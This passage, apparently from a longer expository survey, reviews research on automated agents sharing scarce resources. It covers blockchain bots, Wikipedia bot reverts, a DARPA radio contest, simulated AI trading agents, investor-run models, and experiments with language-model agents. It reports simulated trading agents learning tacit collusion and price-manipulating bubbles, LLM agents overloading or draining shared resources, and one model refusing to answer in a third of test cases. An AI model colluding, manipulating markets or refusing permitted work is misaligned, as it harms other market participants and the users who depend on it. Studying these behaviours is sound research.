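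When capacity is scarce, this bot traffic crowds out other users and pushes up fees. Even when capacity is plentiful, the network's computers must process every failed attempt. Several services for searching blockchain records, including Etherscan, ended free access to their Base data because of the cost of handling so many transactions.

### What faster blocks changed

In July 2025, the blockchain Base divided each two-second block into ten parts of 200 milliseconds, so one auction for early places became ten. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) compared 3,032 arbitrage addresses with 8,053 equally busy addresses that were not competing for position. Relative to that group, the arbitrage bots' priority fees fell by 59%. The share of these fees paid for places in the first tenth of the block fell from 98% to 28%. A bot that missed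 one auction could enter another a fifth of a second later, so it had less reason to outbid everyone for the top of the block.

The comparison is valid only if both groups' fees would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Their fees had moved in parallel in June, which supports this assumption. But Anchuri and colleagues picked the arbitrage bots partly for their high bids, and some of those bids would probably have fallen anyway. When they selected the addresses using only June data, the estimated fall in fees was about a third smaller.

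Speed also matters more in shorter auctions. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that a higher bidder lost to a faster rival in at most 2.7% of contested opportunities, weighted by value. The share of failed transactions across the network rose from 7.8% to 11.4%, but the researchers could not establish whether the faster blocks caused this. Bots on some other networks were already competing mainly on speed. *When Priority Fails* (2025) reports that failed transactions on Arbitrum and ZKsync clustered at the very beginning of blocks, and that bots rarely offered extra fees. In September 2026, Arbitrum's community voted to introduce priority auctions with 125-millisecond rounds.

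### Wikipedia's bots

On Wikipedia, the resource bots share is the text of the articles. Each article has only one current version, so bots with different instructions can keep undoing each other's work. Volunteers write the bots, which mostly follow fixed rules, and revise them when something goes wrong.

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) examined edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They identified 1,549 bots and counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while each human editor reverted other humans an average of 3 times. Bots averaged 185 reverts of other bots on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German one.

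Disputes between bots were slow, with a typical gap of a month between reverts, and some pairs continued for years. In the English edition, among pairs with any reverts between them, 46% of bot pairs had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs. Tsvetkova and colleagues blamed a lack of coordination between the bots' owners.

The averages exaggerate the conflict between bots, because bots make far more edits than people do. About 0.2% of edits by bots on English Wikipedia reverted another bot, whereas 7.9% of human edits reverted another human.

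Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, who had edited Wikipedia for over a decade, doubted that most of these reverts were conflicts. For *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), they collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven language editions up to 2016. They read the histories of individual cases, then used the notes that bots leave with their edits to classify the reverts in articles.

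Xqbot and DarknessBot did the same job, although journalists had presented them as enemies. When someone renames an article, older titles that pointed to it may lead to a page that only points to another page, and bots correct these chains. People had repeatedly changed the punctuation in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and each time a bot updated the links. One bot's update sometimes restored an earlier version of the page, which counted as a revert in the data.

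Maintenance of links like these, and of links between language editions, made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Half of the reverts in articles undid an edit that was at least 62 days old. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never responded on the same article. Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that bots often reverted each other in both directions, but they counted each pair's reverts across all articles. Two bots that maintain the same kind of link will eventually undo each other's work on different articles.

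Some of the reverts were real fights. Mathbot added links to lists of mathematical topics in a format that another bot, FrescoBot, was programmed to shorten. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, until someone noticed and Mathbot's owner fixed the program. In July 2016, a programming error caused Cyberbot II to delete references that AnomieBOT then restored, and the two made 396 reverts on 15 pages. Geiger and Halfaker identified 1.39% of the reverts in the English edition as fights. Across all seven editions, only 3.5% of reverts were fights, possible fights or cases they could not classify.

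Their account is more convincing because they checked what the bots were doing and published their data and code. One of the original findings still holds, however. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) repeats that some pairs of bots reverted each other for years without anyone intervening, and the Mathbot case confirms that this could happen. Such fights were rare, but the simple programs involved did not stop them on their own.

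### A contest for shared radio spectrum

Governments usually prevent interference between radio networks by giving each one its own frequencies, which go unused when the owner has nothing to send. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether adaptive radios could do better by sharing frequencies. Its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge ran for three years and ended in October 2019 with a final between ten teams. The teams competed on Colosseum, which US Ignite describes as a machine with 128 radios that simulates the signals between them.

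One of the teams explains the rules in *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020). Five networks took part in each match. Each had to deliver its own data within set limits on speed and delay while keeping the other four networks above certain thresholds, so a team could not win by taking the whole band.

The networks had been built separately, so they exchanged information in a common message language called CIL. Each network reported which frequencies it was using, where its radios were and how strongly they were transmitting. A network could use these reports to estimate the likely interference on each channel and choose its own frequencies. Wi-Fi devices that cannot detect a neighbouring sensor's signal lack this information.

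In a preliminary event of the DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, six teams' radios carried more traffic than they could have under a fixed frequency plan, and the four other networks in the area also did better, according to Critical Comms' *Spectrum challenge in the 'colosseum'*. After the final, program manager Paul Tilghman said that the teams had fitted 3.5 times more signals into the spectrum than current technology could, according to *DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge $2 Million Dollar Championship Video*. That figure is the organiser's own, and it comes from simulated conditions in which every team wanted to score points.

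The winner, GatorWings from the University of Florida, received $2 million. It had come fifth in an earlier round, and RCR Wireless News reports that it narrowly escaped elimination twice in the final and won by a single point.

### Crawlers and small websites

A website's server is another shared resource. Crawlers, programs that download pages automatically, have multiplied as AI companies collect text to train their models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which competing crawlers took down some small code-hosting websites. The crawlers' owners did not intend this, but the traffic resembled a deliberate attack that floods a site with requests.

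Crawlers can together overload a site even when each one sends requests at a reasonable rate. If a site can answer 100 requests per second and 20 companies' crawlers each send 10, demand is twice the capacity. If the crawlers then repeat the requests that failed, they make the overload worse, as rapid retransmission did on the internet in 1986. Martijn Koster published guidelines for crawler developers in 1993, but compliance was voluntary.

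### Rules and cleverness

On the blockchains, better programs mainly changed which bot won. In 2018, Daian and colleagues released a tool that let bots pay lower fees for the same priority, and soon every serious competitor needed it to keep up. The networks' rules had more influence on how much bots paid overall and how much shared capacity they used. Base's bots paid far less for priority after its auctions became shorter in July 2025, although the bots had not become less capable. Arbitrum had a meaningful minimum fee long before Base did, and arbitrage bots took up a much smaller share of its capacity. That comparison is less conclusive, because the two networks also differed in how they ordered transactions and how fast they produced blocks.

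Wikipedia's bots were too simple for cleverness to matter much. A bot's owner needs approval for each task and has to respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. In 2013, Wikipedia also began to store the links between language editions in a central database, Wikidata, which removed most of the work that had led to reverts. On the Chinese edition, reverts between bots fell from 19,089 that year, when bots were deleting the old links, to 196 in 2016. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe that this change ended the conflicts they had described.

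The scoring rule in the radio contest gave each team a reason to protect its rivals, but its radios also had to predict interference and find free frequencies quickly. The reported results compare adaptive radios with fixed allocation, not with the same radios under a rule that rewarded only their own traffic, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rule. Outside a contest, manufacturers have no scoring rule that rewards them for protecting a competitor's signal.

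On all three platforms, someone could change the rules for every participant. A small website can refuse a crawler's requests only after receiving them, and it cannot control how many other crawlers arrive. Even changing the rules for everyone may only move the problem. Ethereum's private auctions took the bidding wars off the public network, but they also gave builders control over which transactions go into a block, and three builders now produce more than 90% of the blocks.

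## AI trading agents and the concern of central banks, 2023 to 2026

The programs involved in the 2010 crash mainly followed instructions that people had written. Newer trading programs can develop their own strategies through reinforcement learning, in which they try different actions and repeat those that earned the most. The owner sets the goal but may not know how the program has learned to respond to its competitors. The SEC proposed rules on AI in 2023 and has warned that such programs could learn to collude.

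In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested this possibility in a simulated market. They found that the programs earned more than competition should allow, and could do so in two quite different ways.

### A market with informed traders

In each period of the simulation, traders exchange an asset whose true value becomes known when the period ends. Two speculators know the value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the value. Other investors ignore the latest news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, sets the price, and buys or sells whatever the others leave unmatched.

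The speculators reveal part of what they know through their orders. When they buy, the price rises towards the true value, so they earn less on each unit. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each unit the speculators buy raises the price by $1.

| What the speculators do | Units bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | $8.00 | $16 each |
| Both hold back | 3 each | $6.00 | $18 each |
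| One holds back, one takes advantage | 3 and 4.5 | $7.50 | $13.50 and $20.25 |

Holding back benefits both speculators but harms the market, because the price moves only halfway to the true value instead of two thirds of the way, so other investors learn less from it.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs like those that had learned to keep prices high in simulated goods markets. Each program observed the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but not the other program's orders. It chose among 15 order sizes, which gave its table 46,500 entries. The programs earned more than the competitive profit at every level of noise trading. When there was little noise, their profit above the competitive level was about 75% of what a perfect cartel would have gained. This was only about 10% more than the competitive profit, because even a perfect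 cartel gains little in this market.

### Retaliation and "artificial stupidity"

With little noise trading and many investors who ignore the news, the programs learned to retaliate. If the last price was much further from the usual value than it should have been, they traded aggressively in the next period and slightly more than usual in the one after. In the example, a speculator that takes advantage of the other gains $2.25 once, but two periods of full competition would then cost it $4.

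To test for retaliation, the researchers added an unexpected noise order. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all triggered similarly strong reactions, although neither speculator had placed them. Without access to the previous price, the programs lost their extra profit.

Retaliation stops working when there is a lot of noise, because a speculator can no longer infer much from an unusual price about what the other did. It also fails when few investors ignore the news. The market maker then sets the price close to its best estimate of the true value, and speculators have to trade so cautiously to protect their information that the price reveals too little about their orders.

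The programs still earned extra profit under these conditions, because of an error in how they learned. Profits vary more on large orders. If noise traders push the price up by another $10, a speculator buying four units makes $40 less and one buying three makes $30 less. After an unlucky result on a large order, a program lowers its estimate of what that order earns and stops placing it, so the estimate stays too low. If a lucky result makes the estimate too high, the program keeps placing the order and later results bring the estimate back down. Over time, both programs settle on smaller orders, which Dou and colleagues call collusion through "artificial stupidity".

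Measures that prevent retaliation may not prevent the learning error. More noise weakens retaliation but strengthens the error, so profits were highest when noise was very low or very high. Giving future profits less weight in the programs' decisions reduces retaliation but has little effect on the error, which depends mainly on how quickly new results replace earlier ones in the programs' estimates.

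An owner with a better learning program could exploit rivals that make this error. Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how sophisticated their own learning would be, and found that the programs could settle on less advanced methods even though one of them would have gained by upgrading alone. Real firms probably would not hold back in this way, given how much they have spent on being slightly faster than each other.

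The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at one period per second is about eight months to 1,600 years. All the simulated speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept.

### Whether this is collusion

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the term "collusion" in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*. He writes that to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent.

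Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would in a competitive equilibrium and each passes up a short-term gain it could make at the others' expense. Brown's objection is strongest for the learning error, where no trader threatens another and the programs are mistaken about what would be profitable.

The argument is less convincing as a claim that nothing unusual is happening. Informed traders normally limit their orders to avoid moving the price, but the competitive benchmark already allows for that. In the example, each competing speculator buys four units because it accounts for its own effect on the price. Only the further reduction to three counts as collusion, and it makes prices less informative whatever one calls it. The lack of any agreement also makes the problem hard for regulators, who usually look for evidence of communication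 or shared intent.

### Programs that plan a bubble

In later work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied programs that plan ahead instead of only reacting to the latest conditions. These programs learned to steer the price over several periods by buying aggressively together, which created a bubble, and then selling together, which caused a sudden fall. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), the programs exploit "positive-feedback investors", or trend followers.

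For example, speculators might buy at $100 and push the price to $105. Trend followers then take it to $110, and the speculators sell to them before the price falls back. The simpler programs made money by trading too little, which kept prices from moving enough. The planning programs make prices move too much, which threatens stability more directly. This result also comes from a simulated market.

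### Runs on an investment fund

Investors can also harm one another by withdrawing from the same fund. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares how Q-learning programs and language models behave in this situation. The European Central Bank (ECB) published the paper, but it does not represent the bank's official view.

The simulated fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty always stay, and the other 30 decide whether to redeem their share for 1 now or wait for a later payment. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay. If W investors redeem, everyone who stays receives

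payment = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. It therefore makes sense to redeem only if one expects more than 20 others to do the same.

Investors should redeem if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77, regardless of what the others do. Between those values, all 30 staying and all 30 redeeming are both equilibria. The second is a needless run, since everyone would be better off if they all stayed.

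Over 500,000 rounds of training, the Q-learning programs all learned to redeem when θ was below about 0.56 and to stay when it was higher, so they avoided most needless runs.

This changed when the researchers added a risk of default. The fund's investments earned the full return with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The average return was the same, so the best decision did not change. But the programs now redeemed even in much of the range where staying was better regardless of what the others did, and stopped only when θ reached about 0.85.

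The cause is similar to the learning error among the speculators. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems. Staying then pays 2 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest, or 1.60 on average. Each default lowers a program's estimate for staying by 10%, so five defaults in a row reduce it from 1.60 to 0.94, below the 1 that redeeming always pays. The program then switches to redeeming, and because it experiments less as training goes on, it may never correct the mistake. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too.

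When losses were made smaller, so that a default still paid 0.75 but the average return was unchanged, the programs no longer redeemed in cases where staying invested was always better. Slower learning only delayed the runs.

In the language-model version, DeepSeek's R1 model made each investor's decision separately, with no earlier rounds to learn from. Default risk made almost no difference to its decisions, because the model calculated the average payoff. It also correctly determined how many others would have to redeem before staying became the worse choice.

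Between 0.5 and 0.77, however, some of these investors redeemed and others stayed, even though all had the same model and instructions. Anand and colleagues used another language model to analyse the investors' written reasoning. Investors stayed if they expected the others to choose the best joint outcome, and redeemed if they expected the others to play safe or thought both choices equally likely. The withdrawals were partial and harder to predict than the Q-learning programs' all-or-nothing behaviour.

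Giving each investor a slightly different private estimate of θ made their reasoning more alike. All of them now assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold, and total withdrawals closely followed the theoretical prediction.

These results do not show that language models make safer investors. The Q-learning programs had half a million rounds to learn from losses, while the language models decided only once, so the difference may come partly from experience. A language-model agent that remembered past defaults might also become too cautious. The researchers used only one language model and did not mix the two types of investor, although a real market would contain both.

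### Automated advisers that sell together

The DeepSeek investors disagreed even though they were all the same model, but regulators mostly fear that such agents will agree. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work for the US Federal Reserve System, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that agents built on one model share a risk that does not shrink as their number grows.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how large this shared exposure could be for AI agents that manage people's savings. If the views of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the agents' total is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if their views were uncorrelated. The N agents are therefore equivalent to only N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent investors.

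One company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli estimates that at this level of concentration the correlation between agents (ρ) is about 0.49, so a million agents would behave like about two independent investors. Spreading the agents across a very large number of companies would raise that number to only about 3.5 investors, because different companies' models also tend to agree.

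In Kohli's simulation, however, greater concentration did not increase forced selling across the market. The agents' views mostly led them to sell one stock and buy another. Market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules, which worked the same way regardless of which company's model an agent used. Half the agents reduced their holdings when volatility rose above a target, and 30% cut their holdings by half after a client had lost more than 15%.

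Kohli found that the five-day price fall caused by the agents exceeded 0.62% only 1% of the time when they managed 1% of the market. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Because the agents checked risk every day and sold immediately, the threshold was about one and a half to two times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that reviewed each client monthly.

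The table shows how much various remedies changed this fall when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in forced selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | 0% (± 5) |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% (± 3) |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% (± 4) |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| Limiting agents' total trading on days of heavy selling or buying | −35% (± 4) |
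| Giving agents different risk-rule settings | −52% (± 6) |
| The last three remedies together | −63% (± 4) |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients. The random changes made agents trade far more and cost clients about 2.3% a year. The best remedy was different settings for agents that responded to volatility and slower trading for those that responded to losses.

Concentration did matter when a single company's model made an error. A false pessimistic signal to one provider lowered prices by up to 1.05% when 80% of agents used that provider, compared with 0.19% when each provider served a tenth of agents. When the same signal reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference. Agents with similar views also crowded into the same individual shares.

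Kohli's finding about provider diversity depends on how the simulation separates views from risk rules. The simulated agents follow formulas and are not language models. If real agents decided for themselves when to leave the market, a shared model could directly cause market-wide selling. The simulation also omits investors who would anticipate the agents' sales and trade against them, which could soften or deepen the fall.

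The risk-rule mechanism has a real precedent in October 1987, when portfolio insurance formulas covering $60–90 billion of shares called for selling as prices fell. When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents deepened the 40% fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three remedies. In a replay of 2008, they slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they sold early and bought back before the market reached it.

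### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that "deep trading agents", which their own users might not fully understand, could collude in ways that are hard to detect or worsen market swings. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his warning that heads of trading would be held responsible. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

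The Bank of England's tone changed during 2026. In April it rejected the committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that its tests would focus on herding that could worsen selloffs. On 30 June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their objectives had drifted. She added that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that a person could not realistically approve every action. Seers (2026) describes the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that its existing rules were enough.

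In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The Financial Policy Committee also assessed that month what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

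The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. They are testing simulation methods to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The joint work includes Project Logos, a study of language-model agents in a simulated market.

### A market-wide kill switch

Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need a safeguard, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

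Many firms may not be able to switch off their AI models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

A market-wide switch that stopped only AI agents would have the same drawback as the firms' own pauses in 2010. Existing halts stop all trading and respond to prices, so no one has to establish that an AI model is at fault. Anand and colleagues favour safeguards that work whatever type of AI is involved.

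Kohli's results suggest that limiting agents' trading may be more practical than stopping it. On its own, the limit in the table applied on about 15% of days. When agents also had different risk settings and spread out their trades, it applied on only 0.7% of days.

### How far autonomous trading is in use

The evidence that learning agents collude, cause runs or sell together comes from simulations. None of these studies identifies a real market disruption caused by agents that had learned their own strategies.

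A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of finance firms use AI agents, according to Banking Exchange. This figure covers all kinds of tasks. Breeden says trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she expects this could change quickly.

Some agents trade with real money. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and language-model agents manage money on platforms such as RockAlpha and Composer. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. Kohli notes that data on the orders agents place do not yet exist at scale, so nobody can check how closely real agents' trades are correlated.

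## Language-model agents competing for a limited resource, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have used laboratory experiments to study how language-model agents share a fixed capacity or a renewable resource. In a laboratory, unlike in a real market, they can record every choice the agents make. According to *Draining the Energy Commons*, Piatti and colleagues found in 2024 that most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. Takata and colleagues gave 20 agents a version of the El Farol problem, in which each agent decides whether to go to a bar with limited capacity, and let them move around and talk. Mori and Johnson report that these agents formed social groups and that attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity.

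Arthur had expected smarter forecasters to make little difference in the El Farol problem. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by comparing stronger and weaker models, or by comparing groups of agents with a random baseline or a calculated optimum.

### Larger models and overload

In February 2026, Mori and Johnson reported 43 sessions, each with three or four agents and 30 to 100 rounds. In every round, each agent either requested one unit of the resource or held back. It received the group size, the capacity, total demand in the last five to ten rounds and its own results. It was told to win as many rounds as possible, and most agents were also given a personality, such as cautious or optimistic.

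The comparison between models used groups of four agents with a capacity of two. Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. The random baseline was 31.25%.

The baseline is a harsh standard because the agents were trying to win rounds, and an agent that holds back during an overload also wins. If all four agents request with the same probability, the equilibrium probability is about 0.65. At that level, requesting and holding back are equally likely to win, and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as selfish agents choosing at random, and only the larger models did clearly worse. Permanent overload can even be an equilibrium. If three agents always request and the fourth never does, a requester that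 switched to holding back would still lose, because demand would fall to 2, ending the overload.

Model size may not explain all of the gap between larger and smaller models, because the sessions also differed in the agents' personalities and in whether code randomly reversed 15% of their choices. Mori and Johnson give no confidence intervals and say that a fully matched experiment is still needed. Personality alone had a large effect. In groups of three larger models with a capacity of 1, overload occurred in 25% of rounds when all the agents were cautious, 70% when all were contrarian, 81% when all followed trends and 89% when all were optimists. A slightly different mix of personalities could therefore account for much of the gap.

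Mori and Johnson report another result that is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. They sorted the agents into three types by behaviour. In the experiments with four larger models, 19 of the 20 agents belonged to a type whose members made requests during an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. But an overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have made requests during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. The two figures may come from different sessions.

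### Seven very small models

Johnson used models small enough to run on a cheap device. His group of seven agents contained six models from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT), with 124 to 410 million parameters each. These models do not reason about the game. Each receives a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. Code outside the model, which knows the capacity, then adds up the probabilities of all the numbers that would fit. If F is this total, the agent's chance of requesting is

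chance of requesting = p × F + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

where p is the agent's disposition. Suppose the model thinks there will be room with probability 0.8. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and requests 80% of the time, and one with p = 0 does the opposite and requests 20% of the time.

Johnson compared five versions of the population: the random baseline, identical models that learned, different models that did not learn, different models that learned, and different models that learned and formed groups. Diversity and learning increased overload when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and reduced it to almost zero when capacity was above that point. Grouping had the opposite effect. With 15 agents, it lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

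Johnson attributes the turning point to the sizes of the groups. The seven agents usually split into two groups of three and a single agent. One group followed the forecasts and the other did the opposite, so the two tended to request the resource at different times, and demand was typically 3 or 4. A capacity of 4 or more is therefore enough for either group, while a capacity of 2 is too small for either.

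Splitting into groups also limits how far demand can swing. Agents that always act together contribute to the variance in proportion to the square of their number, so the usual split of seven agents into groups of three, three and one gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven act together. Smaller swings cause fewer overloads when capacity is scarce. When capacity is plentiful, agents that don't form groups do even better because their choices are less correlated.

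The random baseline performed best under scarcity, but the comparison is unfair because the code gave its agents the correct request probability, while no other agent had information about the capacity or the group size. The result shows the value of knowing how often to request the resource, more than any advantage of simple models. Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should install identical cheap software, but this would work only if someone supplied the software with the number of cars and the number of stations.

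Code outside the models also did the learning and grouping, and Johnson leaves open whether real devices would form groups on their own. The agents started with dispositions of 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1, which nearly predetermined the split into three, three and one. He reports that the turning point also appears with random starting values.

Johnson also emphasises that some individuals did very well while the system failed. With a capacity of 1, the version with groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% for the random baseline, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time. Holding back counts as a win during an overload, and only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so at most about a tenth of these wins can have come from obtaining the resource. This means that a ventilator that won mostly by holding back would hardly ever transmit.

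### Spare capacity that nobody uses

Ezaki and colleagues tested more recent models in November 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Every group consisted of copies of one model. Besides the tasks described earlier, they studied what happens after a server failure. In this task, sixteen agents each have one job and four rounds to finish it. As before, the large server completes six jobs per round and the small one completes two, but the large server is down for the first two rounds. The status report is two rounds late, so it still shows the large server as unavailable after it recovers.

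Agents can't know that the large server works until one of them tries it. Ezaki and colleagues asked Luna and Haiku agents to choose a server when nobody had yet tried the large one. With the ordinary instructions, or with a reminder of how the reports work, the agents never chose the large server in 1,152 choices. When the report gave each server's status separately, with its own time, adding 69 words to explain that the large server might recover led 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents to try it. With the same explanation but a more compact report, about 1% tried it.

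In a further test, nine agents remained with one round to go, and all of them saw a record showing that the large server had completed a job. They could finish at most eight more jobs. If each agent independently chose the large server with the probability that maximised finished jobs, they would finish 7.40 on average.

| Model | Jobs finished | With a different random number for each agent |
|---|---|---|
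| GPT-6 Luna | 6.04 | about 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.88 | 7.42 |

Four of the models sent almost every request to the large server and left the small one idle. Gemini made the opposite mistake and sent 147 of 216 requests to the small server. With random numbers, Opus finished fewer jobs because it refused to answer in a third of cases, and each refusal counted as waiting.

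All the agents in a group received the same text and therefore chose each server with the same probabilities. Ezaki and colleagues measured these probabilities in some groups and used them to predict how many jobs other groups would finish. Where choices varied, the predictions were off by an average of only 0.056 jobs.

Telling the agents how many others were competing did not reliably spread them between the servers. Haiku still always chose the large server, and Luna's choices became more spread out with one report layout and less with the other. Sol made its unanimous choices while using a moderate amount of reasoning, so extra reasoning did not help by itself either. A rule worked well when it settled every agent's choice. Sol and Haiku finished 7.46 jobs when agents with a random number below 0.22 had to use the small server and all others had to use the large one. When the rule bound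 only the agents below 0.22 and left the others free to choose, Luna did worse than with no rule.

Making the same choice does not always reduce the number of jobs a group finishes. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round, groups that all chose the large server still finished every job that could be finished. The agents in the experiment also had unusually similar information. Agents with different owners would normally have different instructions and histories, which might spread out their choices as the random numbers did for Sol and Gemini.

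### Warnings and what agents see of one another

A shared message can also lead agents to make the same choice and stick to it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 GPT agents chose between two roads for 60 rounds. When agents knew only their own past travel times, they switched back and forth together. Giving them traffic figures reduced these swings, and a simple tip brought traffic on the two roads close to balance. When a one-sentence warning was added to the tip, about 96% of the agents used the same road and stayed there. Their trips took 95 minutes, and any one of them could have cut this to 26 by switching roads.

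Round after round, the agents avoided the emptier road, probably because each expected the others to take it. People who received the warning took that road. The agents' behaviour is not an equilibrium, and it differs from El Farol, where agents switch as soon as a shared forecast turns out to be wrong.

Giving agents more information about each other can also do harm. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested ten copies of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B in six games of 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result. Added connections let an agent also see what certain others had done, and the number of connections ranged from none to all 90 possible. In games where everyone gains by making the same choice, more connections helped or made no difference. In a bar game with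 room for seven of the ten agents, the group's total score tended to fall as connections increased.

Agents in the bar game tended to avoid what they saw others doing, so those that saw the same crowd were likely to stay away together. The group's score also depended on who saw whom. With 40 connections, the worst arrangement had two tightly connected halves joined by a single bridge. In the bar game and two games about contributing to a common good, groups with this arrangement scored 13% to 33% lower than groups with the best one.

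The study used only one small model and one game about crowding. Ilami and Heydari also adjusted the bar's capacity and description because the agents all stayed at home under other settings. Their result is good evidence that more information can hurt, but not that it usually does.

### Emptying a shared energy reserve

An overloaded server recovers in the next round, but overusing some other resources reduces what is available later. *Draining the Energy Commons* describes an energy store shared by four households, with a copy of the same model making each household's decisions. The study comprised 180 runs of 24 rounds each, using GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. Each agent had to keep its own household supplied. It was told that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but was not asked to protect the store. The agents could not communicate or see what the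 others had taken.

The store refills most quickly when it is half full:

energy added per round = r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here S is the energy in the store, K is its capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and r is the rate of renewal. The maximum renewal is rK/4. Together, the households needed 11 kWh from the store each night, and the researchers varied r to put this demand above or below the maximum.

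With r = 0.611, the store can regain at most 9.17 kWh per round. If the households took 11 kWh every round from a half-full store, it would fall from 30 to 28.2 kWh in the first round. The store refills more slowly as it drops further below half full, so the losses would grow and it would be empty in the tenth round. The households could have avoided this by using about 1.8 kWh less per round, under 5% of their total consumption.

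The table shows how far the store was, on average over a run, below the level at which it refills fastest.

| Demand compared with maximum renewal | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

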